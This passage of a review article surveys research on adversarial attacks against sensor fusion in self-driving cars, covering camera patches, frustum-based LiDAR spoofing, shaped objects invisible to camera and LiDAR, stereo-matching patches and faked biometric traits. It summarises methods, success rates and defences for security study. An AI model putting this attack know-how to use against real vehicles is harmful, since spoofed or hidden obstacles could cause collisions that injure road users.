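The last column shows that the clean inputs still contained the answers the model missed. Two clean inputs were enough to detect cars with an average precision above 90%, but the model that also received the attacked input fell below 15%. After the attacker replaced a word in each sentence of the movie reviews, the model was right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

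The text result fits the idea of modality preference, since text carries most of the information about a speaker's opinion. Modality preference explains the LiDAR result less well. A car detector was almost as accurate without the LiDAR depth map as with it, presumably because the stereo cameras supply similar information, yet attacking that map did the most damage. A designer who measured only accuracy on clean data would have concluded that the map hardly mattered.

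The researchers also trained a separate model for each modality and averaged the outputs, but the attacks still reduced action accuracy to 0.0%. As with the one false sensor reading, a large enough error in one output outweighs the correct ones in an average. On the kitchen videos and the driving data, three modalities were not significantly better than one under the same attack.

An attacker may not need to know the fusion method or anything about the other inputs. In a further test, the researchers built the attack using only a model of the targeted modality, and they report that it can still succeed against the fused system.

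These results are strong evidence that ordinary fusion is a poor defence, but only against an attacker who can edit the data inside the system. Nobody showed how to make a real LiDAR produce the altered depth map. The experiment also did not test disturbing two of the car detector's three inputs at once, which a physical attack on a camera could do because the stereo depth map is computed from camera images. The models tested were undefended, and the same researchers found that a fusion layer trained to compare the inputs recovered much of the lost performance.

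### Camera patches against camera-LiDAR detectors

A printed patch is a more realistic threat than an edited depth map. Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera, even though the detectors appeared to depend more on LiDAR. In BEVFusion-PKU, one of the six, the LiDAR part alone had a published mAP of 0.649 and the camera part alone 0.227, while the fused model reached 0.679. When the researchers randomly altered a growing share of the camera pixels or the LiDAR points, the fused detectors' performance fell far more from the LiDAR noise. An engineer could easily have concluded from these results that the camera was too unimportant to attack.

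The researchers first measured which parts of the image an attacker could exploit. For each detector, they searched for a disturbance and a mask that controlled where it applied. The search was designed to lower the detector's confidence in the objects while penalizing every area the mask left open, so the areas that stayed open were those where changing the pixels did the most damage. In four of the six fusion models (TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting), these areas lay mostly on the cars and pedestrians. In the two BEVFusion models, they covered the whole scene, including the road.

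To exploit this, the researchers digitally placed a 2 × 2.5 metre patch on the road, seven metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. They designed the patch using 245 frames of the recording and tested it on the other 245.

| Detector | mAP without patch | mAP with patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 |
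| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The paper's summary reports the drop from 0.824 to 0.353 for both BEVFusion models, but its detailed results show that drop only for BEVFusion-PKU. That model's average precision for pedestrians fell further, from 0.990 to 0.242. The patch had almost no effect on the other four fusion models or on BEVFormer, which uses no LiDAR and scored higher than BEVFusion-PKU with the patch in place. In this test, how a detector processed the image evidently mattered more than whether it used LiDAR.

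The likely reason is the network that extracts the image features. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image, so a patch on the road can affect the features of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the other models used a ResNet, which works mainly with small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects. This is only one retrained model, but it supports their advice to prefer a ResNet when patches on the background are a concern.

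A patch on the target itself worked against every detector. The researchers put a one-metre-square patch on the rear of the vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of the surface. The six fusion models' average confidence in that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and each model's average ended below 0.3, the minimum for counting an object as detected. Detection of other objects hardly changed. Confidence fell by 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer and by an average of 79% for the fusion models, so the LiDAR may have reduced the effect a little, but not enough to keep the vehicle detected.

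The patches also worked outside the original recordings, within limits. In a simulated intersection, a road patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians from 0.457 to 0.184. For a physical test, the researchers photographed three people near a printed patch and inserted the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames with matching geometry, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. The average confidence score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

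The patches become less effective with distance. A larger road patch, three metres by five, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at nine metres, by only 9% at nine and a half metres, and by almost nothing at ten. Patches on a vehicle worked from further away if they were big enough. In simulation, the one-metre patch still cut DeepInteraction's confidence in the vehicle by 78% at 15 metres, while a half-metre patch cut it by only 4%. The danger is therefore greatest in slow traffic, at intersections and in car parks, where a car may get close to an object and then fail to detect it.

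The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, as well as recordings of the target or the scene. The researchers did not test decision-level fusion, which the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware use. But the results show that a misleading image can cause a fused detector to err even when the LiDAR reading is correct.

### Why radar looked safer than the camera

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for cameras and radar. They tested two models that detect objects (RADIANT and CRN) and three that estimate how far away each part of the scene is (RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN). They disturbed one modality at a time, using eight kinds of disturbance for the front camera and three for the radar (wrong distances, extra "ghost" points and missing points).

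The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with radar distances that were off by 200%. It shows the change in mAP for the detectors and the change in the mean error of the estimated distance for the other models.

| Model | Measure | Blurred camera | Wrong radar distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | mAP | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | distance error | +175% | +21% |
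| Cam&mmWave | distance error | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | distance error | +333% | +17% |

(The percentages are safer to compare than the raw scores, because the clean results differ between the two sets of tests. CRN, for example, starts at an mAP of 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests. The paper also lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA. The other set shows a rise of 116%.)

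Even the mildest blur of this kind raised the distance error by 48% in RC-PDA and by 251% in Cam&mmWave. The other radar disturbances had little effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP by only 3%, and both detectors scored slightly higher with 10% more points added as ghosts than on clean data.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. The detectors typically find candidate objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match one of them. They also give less weight to points with low confidence. This filtering removes many false points before they can affect the result, but it also makes a working radar less useful when the image is bad. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the detector may discard the radar points that would have revealed the person.

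The study used preset disturbances and did not search for the most harmful radar input, so the small losses in the table do not establish how radar would fare under a worst-case attack. The study did not test, for example, an attacker who knew the filtering rule and placed a few ghost points next to real objects, where they would match a candidate and pass the filter. There is also no common scale for comparing a blurred image with a wrong distance.

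### The earlier dispute over fake faces and fingerprints

Biometrics researchers argued about the same question more than a decade ago. A system that checks both face and fingerprint compares each with a stored record, scores each comparison, and accepts the person if the combined score exceeds a threshold. Many people assumed that an intruder would have to fake both traits.

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined what happens when an intruder successfully fakes only one biometric trait. They proposed two fusion rules that consider how secure each trait is as well as how closely it matches, and found them more robust than traditional rules. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, reported that a face-and-fingerprint system falsely accepted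 far more intruders when they faked either trait. They also argued that every added trait gives an intruder another point to attack.

Suppose the system adds a face score and a fingerprint score, and accepts a total of at least 1.0. A genuine user typically scores 0.9 on each trait, and an impostor 0.2. An impostor without any fakes gets 0.4 and is rejected. If the same impostor presents a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint, the total rises to 1.1 and the system accepts them, even though their face still scores only 0.2.

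The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the fake is a perfect copy. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the 2009 study simulated fakes instead of making them. It drew their scores at random from those of genuine users, as if every fake were as good as the real thing. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) had already tested this assumption with actual fakes. It confirmed that an intruder can defeat a face-and-fingerprint system by faking one trait, but concluded that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic. Akhtar's thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), found that how well the assumption fits depends on the trait, the matching algorithm and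 how the intruder makes the fake.

The real fakes included fingers made of silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, photographs of faces on paper or a laptop screen, and wearable masks. Their scores usually lay between those of impostors and those of genuine users. Biggio and colleagues later described this with a simple formula:

$$S_{\text{fake}} = \alpha\,S_{\text{genuine}} + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{impostor}}$$

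A perfect fake has $\alpha = 1$ and a useless one has $\alpha = 0$. In the example above, a fake fingerprint gets the impostor in only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.86. Real fakes vary, so the formula treats $\alpha$ as random. Fake fingerprints in particular produced many low scores but also some high ones, so an intruder who can make and try several fakes has a better chance than the average fake would give.

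The attacks on edited depth maps have the same weakness as the simulated perfect fingerprints, because they assume that the attacker can produce any input within the budget. The camera patches are closer to the tests with physical fakes. Both kinds of evidence show that attacking one modality can be enough to overturn the fused result, but the physical tests also show how much the result depends on practical details such as the size of a patch or the material of a fake finger.

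Opinions also differed on whether a fused system is better than a single one. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) concluded that fused systems are generally more robust to fakes than systems with a single trait, though not always. Planning for perfect fakes can also shut out genuine users. In the example, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2 would stop even a perfect fake fingerprint, but it would also reject a genuine user who scores 0.9 on the face and, because of a cut finger, only 0.25 on the fingerprint.

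## Attacks that mislead several sensors at once

In the attacks described so far, the untouched sensors still supplied enough correct information for a better fusion method to find the right answer. An attacker who misleads every sensor removes that possibility. Many designers consider this unlikely because the attacker must succeed against every sensor at once. How unlikely it is depends on whether those successes are independent.

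### Independent failures and common causes

If an attack fools any given sensor 10% of the time and the failures are independent, it fools three sensors together in 0.1% of attempts and ten together in one of every ten billion.

A common cause is one event or weakness that makes several sensors fail together. Mud from a passing lorry, for example, can cover a camera and a LiDAR at the same moment. Suppose that 5% of attack attempts exploit a common cause that fools every sensor. In the other 95%, each sensor fails independently at a rate of about 5.3%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. With $c$ for the share of attempts that exploit the common cause, $q$ for the failure rate in the remaining attempts and $n$ for the number of sensors:

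$$P(\text{all } n \text{ sensors fooled}) = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

| Sensors | All fooled, independent failures | All fooled, common cause in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |
| 100 | practically never | 5% |

An engineer who tested each sensor separately would measure 10% in both cases and could not tell which column applied. Adding sensors shrinks $q^n$ towards zero but does not change $c$.

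An extra sensor therefore helps little if it shares the weakness. Adding a fourth sensor of the same sort to a system with three leaves the chance of joint failure at about 5%. If the common cause doesn't affect the fourth sensor, and that sensor fails independently 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%. An attacker who finds a reliable common cause can also raise the 5% figure by using that cause in every attempt.

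### One object that misleads camera and LiDAR

An object's shape affects both camera and LiDAR data, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles. Shape determines where the laser pulses reflect and changes the light and shade in the image. Stickers and paint change only an object's appearance, so they barely affect the LiDAR's measurements of position. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* therefore relies on the shape of a printable road object. Its search started from an ordinary traffic cone, bench or toy car and moved points on the surface by up to 2 cm in each direction until neither the camera's detector nor the LiDAR's found the object.

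The attacker in this study has white-box access to both detectors and has recorded camera and LiDAR data on the road where the object will stand. The researchers took detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both use decision-level fusion, and tested four LiDAR-camera pairs. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could detect it.

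They first inserted the objects digitally into 100 KITTI scenes per object type. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench, and 91% to 97% for the toy car, depending on the pairing. Random changes of about the same average size hid the cone from one pairing in only 8% of scenes, so a damaged or badly made cone would rarely have the same effect. With a limit of 0.5 cm instead of 2 cm, the search still succeeded in 76% of scenes.

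In a physical test, the researchers drove a car with a LiDAR around two cubes, each 75 cm wide. The detector found the ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. *Demo*, a short description of the same project by Cao, Wang and colleagues, compares the altered cube to a strange-looking rock. The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested camera and LiDAR together on a model road, using a printed cone less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one detector found an ordinary cone at 19 of the same positions.

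To test a whole driving system, the researchers ran Apollo in a simulator at 30 km/h. Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. These results are strong evidence that two different sensors can share a weakness, but the researchers did not drive a real car at a full-sized altered cone or test feature-level fusion.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, did test feature-level fusion, using a detector called MMF. Their object sits on a car's roof and is meant to hide that car or make the detector report a vehicle that isn't there. The attacker again has white-box access and can change the object's shape and colours, but here one object has to work on every car in a dataset. All the tests were digital, on KITTI and XENITH, a larger set of recordings from North American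 cities.

The object always appeared in the data from both sensors. The researchers varied which sensor's data the search was designed to exploit, and also tested objects with random shapes and colours. The table shows how often the attack caused a missed car or a false detection. The LiDAR-only figures come from an earlier attack on a detector without a camera.

| Detector | Search aimed at | KITTI | XENITH |
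|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | no search (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| | LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| | camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| | both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Whether adding the camera helped depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of an attacker who considered only the LiDAR from about 33% to 10% on one dataset and 15% on the other. Against an attacker who exploited both sensors, the fused detector did about as badly as the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and clearly worse on XENITH.

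This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it first appears, because on XENITH, aiming at both sensors gained the attacker only 0.2 percentage points over aiming at the camera alone. Most of the damage came through the image, much as it did with the camera patches that Cheng and colleagues tested. The altered traffic cone is a better example because both the camera's detector and the LiDAR's detector had to fail.

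### Adding radar, or repairing the weakness

The researchers who built the cone suggested radar as a sensor that might not share the weakness. They did not test it, and they warned that an object's shape also affects radar returns.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked a system that uses camera, LiDAR and radar. They designed a single type of object that interferes with all three sensors at once, and describe it as cheap and easy to make. In experiments on a real vehicle testbed, two small objects of this type continuously hid a target vehicle from the victim car's perception system. Khan and colleagues list the attack as white-box.

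So radar is not guaranteed to fail independently of the other two sensors. The result is weaker evidence about how much effort an attack takes. An object that has to mislead three sensors may be harder to design than one that has to mislead two, even if both designs eventually work.

Designers can also try to repair the shared weakness. Smoothing the inputs lowered the altered cone's success rate to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect. Retraining a camera detector on attacked images lowered the altered bench's success rate to 69%. Tu and colleagues got a larger improvement from adversarial training, which cut their attack's success on XENITH from 49.8% to 15.0% but lowered average precision on clean data by about half a percentage point. The training was much better at recovering missed cars than at preventing false detections.

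### False points that the camera cannot contradict

An attacker may not need to mislead the camera. A camera image shows an object's direction but does not measure its distance, so an image of a car is consistent with the car being at any distance along that line of sight. The car's possible positions form a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Engineers call the relevant part of this pyramid a frustum.

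Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues used this gap for what they call the frustum attack, in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). The attacker sends false signals to the LiDAR so that it registers points at the wrong distance but inside the frustum of a real car. The fusion system projects those points onto the image, finds a car there, and takes this as confirmation of the false object. The camera correctly detects a car in that direction, but only the LiDAR measures distance, and the attacker controls the LiDAR.

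The attacker knows nothing about the perception software and cannot interfere with the camera. They need only the approximate position of another vehicle and a device that can add as many as 200 false LiDAR points. This attacker is much weaker than the white-box attacker who designs an object.

The researchers first placed the false points without regard to what the camera could see. These attacks often fooled LiDAR-only detectors at close range, but they succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models. (Nearly 40% of the detections from the fourth, EPNET, were false even without an attack.) This is good evidence that a second sensor protects against an attacker who ignores it.

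The frustum attack removed most of that protection. The researchers simulated over 75 million attacks on KITTI data against seven detectors, three LiDAR-only and four fused. For each car, they varied the number of false points and their position, from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. With every detector, at least one combination produced a false object for nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away. For nearly all the detectors, the minimum number of points needed averaged fewer than 20. The attack could also hide real cars. With every detector except EPNET, at least one combination worked for half of the cars at 35 metres.

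A car can count as attackable even if most attacks on it fail. If only one combination in a hundred worked on each car, every car would still count. The figure describes an attacker who happens to choose the right combination or can try many. An attacker with one chance and settings chosen in advance would do worse.

A single false detection may have little effect, because driving systems track objects over time and discard implausible jumps. The researchers therefore moved the false points gradually. In one simulated case, the attacker made ten attempts over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections. It then predicted that a car at an intersection would hit the victim in just over a second. In another, five attempts over one second made the vehicle ahead appear to pull away, which could lead automatic cruise control to speed up towards it.

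They also tested Apollo, which braked hard for a false object. The test was a replay, not a live drive. They recorded sensor data in a simulator, added the false points, ran Apollo on the altered data, and played back its commands.

The physical test used real spoofing hardware and a real LiDAR. The spoofer placed false points at chosen distances behind a target car and moved them steadily, and did so again with the car in motion. However, the LiDAR and the spoofer both stood still, so the test did not show that an attacker could keep aiming at a moving LiDAR.

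### Matching false content in two sensors

The most direct way to defeat a comparison between sensors is to give them all matching false readings. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose doing this with two devices. One would project an infrared pattern that the camera's software mistakes for a pedestrian or a car, and the other would make the LiDAR register a matching cluster of points at the same place. Unlike the altered cone, this attack uses a separate physical cause for each false reading, and the attacker coordinates them so that the readings agree.

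The proposed attacker doesn't know the perception models' internal parameters, but can estimate how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other. The attacker needs this estimate to work out which part of the image corresponds to the chosen spot on the road.

Khan and Hasan simulated the outcome of the attack instead of building the devices. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian or a car into a recorded KITTI image and added a matching cluster of points to the recorded LiDAR data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The perception system reported the false object at the intended place, with a confidence above 0.5, in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

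It is unclear how much of this success depended on agreement between the sensors. Khan and Hasan describe the target as an early-fusion pipeline that uses the PointPillars detector, but Hallyburton and colleagues classify PointPillars as LiDAR-only, and false LiDAR points alone can fool it. Khan and Hasan report no test that altered only the LiDAR data or put the picture and the points in different places. If the LiDAR points alone would have succeeded about 85% of the time, the false picture contributed nothing.

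The 85.5% success rate is also partly a measure of how well the detector recognises pedestrians and cars. If the inserted data were identical to what a real pedestrian would produce in both sensors, a perfect detector would report a pedestrian every time. The experiment supports the conclusion that realistic false data will usually cause a false detection. Whether the attack is a serious threat depends mostly on whether somebody can produce such data outside a computer.

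### When agreement is evidence

People trust two witnesses who tell the same story more than one, but not if the witnesses have prepared the story together. The same applies to sensors. Take the sensors from the first table, let "fooled" mean that a sensor reports a pedestrian who is not there, and assume that no sensor ever misses a real one. If all $n$ sensors report a pedestrian during a possible attack, their agreement multiplies the odds that the pedestrian is real by

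$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)\,q^n} \le \frac{1}{c}$$

With three independent sensors the factor is 1,000, and with ten it is ten billion. If the common cause is present in 5% of attempts, the factor is about 20 for three sensors and never rises above 20, however many sensors agree. If the attacker can make the sensors agree in every attempt, $c$ and the factor are both 1, so agreement no longer distinguishes a real pedestrian from a false one.

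This doesn't make comparison useless. It forces the attacker to produce agreement, and many attackers can't. The low success of the carelessly placed LiDAR points shows how much difference that can make. But a designer who treats agreement as proof has to explain why one attacker could not have produced it, and "the sensors use different physics" is not a sufficient explanation, given that one printed shape misled both a camera and a LiDAR. The explanation also has to cover the particular fact on which the sensors agree. In the frustum attack, the camera's agreement was good evidence that a car was present and no evidence about how far away it was. (A camera in a second position could supply some.)

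### Does coordination make these attacks impractical?

Defenders of fusion argue that deceiving several sensors together is much harder than the success rates suggest, because it requires timing, alignment and equipment, and researchers who study these attacks largely agree. Khan and colleagues, whose review proposes the two-device attack, estimate that the false camera and LiDAR signals would have to match to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm in 50 milliseconds, so a longer delay could easily separate the false image from the false LiDAR points. Sunlight and distance weaken an infrared projection, and many car cameras have filters that block most infrared light. An overly strong projection can saturate the camera and make the false object less convincing.

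The difficulty also limits the research. Of the 48 studies in the review, only seven attacked fused systems, and four of those changed more than one sensor. Three of the four used the physical objects described above, and the other targeted the LiDAR and GPS that a car uses to locate itself. Only 15 of the 48 included any real-world test. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the cost of synchronised equipment, simulators that don't model such attacks well, and the belief that fusion is already secure.

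There are too few studies to show how often coordinated attacks would work in traffic. The small number also gives little reassurance, since few people have tried such attacks. The review covers only peer-reviewed work on road vehicles published from 2019 to 2025, so it contains little evidence about failed attempts.

The reply is strongest against attacks that use two devices. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* uses a single object partly for this reason, since separate attacks on the two sensors would need precise synchronisation. With a single object, both sensors observe the same surface in the same place, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise anything or be present. The miniature cone and the three-sensor vehicle tests provide physical evidence that this can work.

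The object attacks require less careful timing, but they assume full access to the detectors, and an object made for one system can be much less effective against another. Toy cars designed for one pairing of Apollo and Autoware detectors fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time. In the study by Tu and colleagues, an object designed on one dataset succeeded only 17% to 18% of the time on the other, about twice the rate of a random object. Keeping models secret may therefore give manufacturers some protection, though attackers can buy or rent a car and examine its software.

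The frustum attack needs neither the software nor a second device, so the objection about coordination hardly applies to it. The physical tests left one problem unsolved, which was aiming at a moving car. For the two-device phantom, an attacker has to aim both devices at the moving car and keep the two false signals in the same place as it approaches. None of these studies has shown that an attacker can do this outside a simulation.

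## Attacks on systems with several cameras or viewpoints

A second camera in a different position can supply the distance information that was missing in the frustum attack, and further cameras can cover areas that a parked lorry hides from the first. But adding a view is different from adding a modality, because all cameras respond to light, so fog, glare and paint affect every one of them. Developers also usually process all the images with the same network and parameters, so a pattern that exploits a weakness in that network may be a common cause of failure in every view.

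The distance between the cameras also matters. Two cameras a metre apart on the same car view an object 20 metres ahead from directions that differ by less than three degrees, so a sticker looks almost the same to both. Cameras on opposite sides of the object see different surfaces.

### Stereo cameras

A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures the disparity $d$, the number of pixels by which the point has shifted. With a distance $b$ between the cameras and a focal length of $f$ pixels, the distance to the point is

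$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

With $f = 640$ and $b = 0.54$ metres, a car 10 metres away shifts by about 35 pixels, and one 20 metres away by about 17. The shift determines the distance as long as the system matches the right points, so an attacker tries to corrupt the matching.

In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) showed that tiny pixel changes can make stereo networks estimate the wrong disparity. They attacked three networks on KITTI images, with full access to each network and a separate change for each camera's image. The table shows the share of pixels with a wrong disparity after a single-step gradient attack. The budgets limit how much each pixel can change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the larger one is about 5 of 255 levels.

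| Network | No attack | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepPruner | 1.2% | 5.9% | 59.9% |
| PSMNet | 3.3% | 38.1% | 97.3% |

Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than three pixels and more than 5%. For the camera in the example, an error of three pixels can change the estimated distance from 10 to 11 metres, so the table does not show how large the errors were.

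An attacker who changed only the left image could raise PSMNet's error to 97.0% at the larger budget, almost as high as by changing both images. At smaller budgets, attacks on one image were weaker than attacks on two. AANet and DeepPruner, which explicitly compare features from the two images, were more robust than PSMNet, which leaves the comparison to learned filters. Retraining PSMNet on attacked images cut its error under a newly computed attack from 97.3% to 13.8% and raised its error on clean images by only about 0.4 percentage points.

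Wong and colleagues did not consider their attack practical, because an attacker rarely has full access to a network and cars usually carry other distance sensors. Their stronger attacks also took about 30 seconds per image pair. A printed pattern avoids this delay, but it has to work from both camera positions at once. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, added this requirement to the usual gradient search and tested the resulting patches on nine networks. The patches generally worked against the network they were made for but rarely against another. Across the 72 pairings of different networks, they corrupted less than 10% of the patch area in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on which stage of the matching the search targeted.

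The researchers then stopped adjusting pixels and searched about 44,000 simple designs, using only the networks' outputs. The best designs mostly had sharp edges, cut-out holes and identical tiled blocks. These patches corrupted more than half of the patch area in 60% of the pairings and at least 10% in all of them.

The formula for distance shows why repetition is a problem. If the blocks are $w$ wide and the system matches a block in one image to the one $k$ places along in the other, the estimated distance becomes

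$$z' = z\,\frac{b}{b - kw}$$

In a road test by Liu and colleagues, the cameras were 30 cm apart and the blocks 10 cm wide. A mismatch of one block would make a patch at 10 metres appear to be at either 7.5 or 15 metres. A third camera could help, although the study did not test this. If it stood 37 cm from the first, the same mismatches between those two cameras would give 7.9 or 13.7 metres, so only the true distance would fit both pairs of cameras.

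Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, designed a texture that covers a whole car, rather than a patch on part of it, and makes the car's estimated distance blend into the background. In a simulator connected to Apollo, the victim car hit the textured car in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo network. Flat patches from two earlier attacks caused collisions in 4% to 17% of runs, and an ordinary car caused none. The larger coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the designers of the earlier patches had also simplified the stereo geometry.

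Another of their tests isolated the effect of camera position. When the search drew the car from the left camera's position for both images, the finished texture changed the estimated distance for only 1.9% of the car's pixels. Using the correct position for each camera raised this to 57.3%. The second camera thus defeated an attack that ignored it, much as the camera did with carelessly placed LiDAR points. Accounting for the second camera required a more accurate simulation, but not a second object or access to the cameras.

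### Surround-view detectors

Many surround-view detectors merge images from all the cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, compared such detectors with others on nuScenes recordings. One of their tests used only objects in the narrow zones where the views of two neighbouring cameras overlap. They digitally placed a patch on each object, facing the car, and projected it correctly into both images. The attacker had full access to the detector and could use a new patch in every frame.

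The scores are nuScenes detection scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine mAP with how accurately the detector places and sizes its boxes. Patch sizes are relative to the object.

| Detector | How it uses the inputs | No patch | 5% patch | 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | each image separately | 32.5 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| DETR3D | all images, no grid | 39.1 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| BEVDet | all images, grid | 33.8 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
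| BEVDepth | all images, grid | 37.7 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| BEVFormer | all images, grid | 45.0 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| TransFusion | images and LiDAR, no grid | 66.8 | 63.7 | 62.8 |
| BEVFusion | images and LiDAR, grid | 66.4 | 54.2 | 50.8 |

Merging the camera views improved detection on clean images but made it worse under attack. BEVFormer, which merges the views, went from 12.5 points ahead of FCOS3D, which processes each image separately, to 7.9 points behind. Adding LiDAR, which the patches did not affect, gave far more protection than merging more images.

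FCOS3D may have done better because it processes each image separately, so one patch had to mislead it twice. This explanation fits the results of a test on all objects, in which the attacker made a separate patch for each object in each image. With 10% patches, FCOS3D, DETR3D and BEVFormer all ended between 11 and 12.5 points. But FCOS3D differs from the other detectors in other ways too, so the experiment does not prove that its separate processing of images made the difference.

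The researchers explain the grid's weakness differently. A map of the whole surroundings contains many empty cells where an attack can create a false object. When they changed every pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, the features that BEVFormer and DETR3D extracted from the images shifted by almost the same amount. But BEVFormer's mAP fell from 37.0 to 6.3, one of the lowest results among the camera-only detectors. In the example they inspected, the disturbed features activated empty parts of the grid, and the detector reported objects there.

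*SABER* (2025), which proposes adversarial objects against these detectors, summarizes earlier work differently, describing bird's-eye-view grids and the use of several frames as generally improving robustness to changed pixels and patches. The measurements by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues contradict this for attacks tailored to a single frame, but support it for ordinary faults such as blurred images, on which BEVFormer scored 38.9 and DETR3D 29.8.

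They also partly support it when one patch has to work many times. BEVFormer scored 24.0 when the attacker used one fixed 10% patch for each class of object, and 11.0 when the attacker could tailor every patch. BEVFormer also uses its grid from earlier frames, which may explain why it resisted the fixed patches slightly better than DETR3D. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) also reports that clean information from earlier frames can weaken an attack.

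An attacker can't change a printed patch from frame to frame, so the results for fixed patches are closer to a real threat. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection* (2025) describes a physical test in which a printed poster on the road caused false detections. Even a wrinkled poster worked in 103 of 256 cases. But the test used a single front camera, so it does not show how a surround-view system would have responded.

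### Data from other vehicles

Cars can also use radio to share what they detect, which gives each car views from places it has not reached. To exploit this, an attacker needs control of one participating car's messages. The attacker can then send any LiDAR points, features or bounding boxes that the receiving software accepts, and doesn't have to print a pattern that looks right from two positions.

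Other cars can contradict a false report about a place only if they can see that place. Suppose each honest car has a 40% chance of seeing any given place, independently of the others, and the attacker can choose which of 50 places to send a false report about.

| Honest cars | A random place is hidden from all of them | At least one of 50 places is hidden from all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | almost 100% |
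| 5 | 7.8% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

If a designer tested random lies against five honest cars, the cars could contradict 92% of them. But the liar would still almost always find a place that no other car could check. With 20 cars, the liar would almost never find one, so in this model adding views makes the attack much harder.

The probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the defender, because one lorry can block the view of several cars. Sharing is also most useful for places that other cars can't see. A pedestrian behind the lorry may be visible to only one participant, and a receiver that ignored every unconfirmed report would lose that warning. Contradictions between reports help only if the fusion method uses them. Adding participants also gives an attacker more chances to send false reports. If an attacker controls each car with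 a probability of 1%, a group of 20 contains at least one compromised car 18% of the time.

### An object seen by five cameras

An object normally appears in at most two of the six images from the nuScenes car. Five views of one object usually require cameras placed around it, for example at a crossroads or on several cars. If five cameras surround a parked car, spaced 72 degrees apart, at most three can see a flat patch on one side of it, and some of those see it at a steep angle.

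Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the angle by turning printed patches in front of a small vehicle with stereo cameras. The table shows the share of the patch with a wrong disparity.

| Patch turned by | Pixel-optimised patch | Repeated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 45° left | 3.8% | 54.7% |
| 30° left | 19.2% | 60.6% |
| 30° right | 12.1% | 64.3% |
| 45° right | 2.2% | 57.0% |

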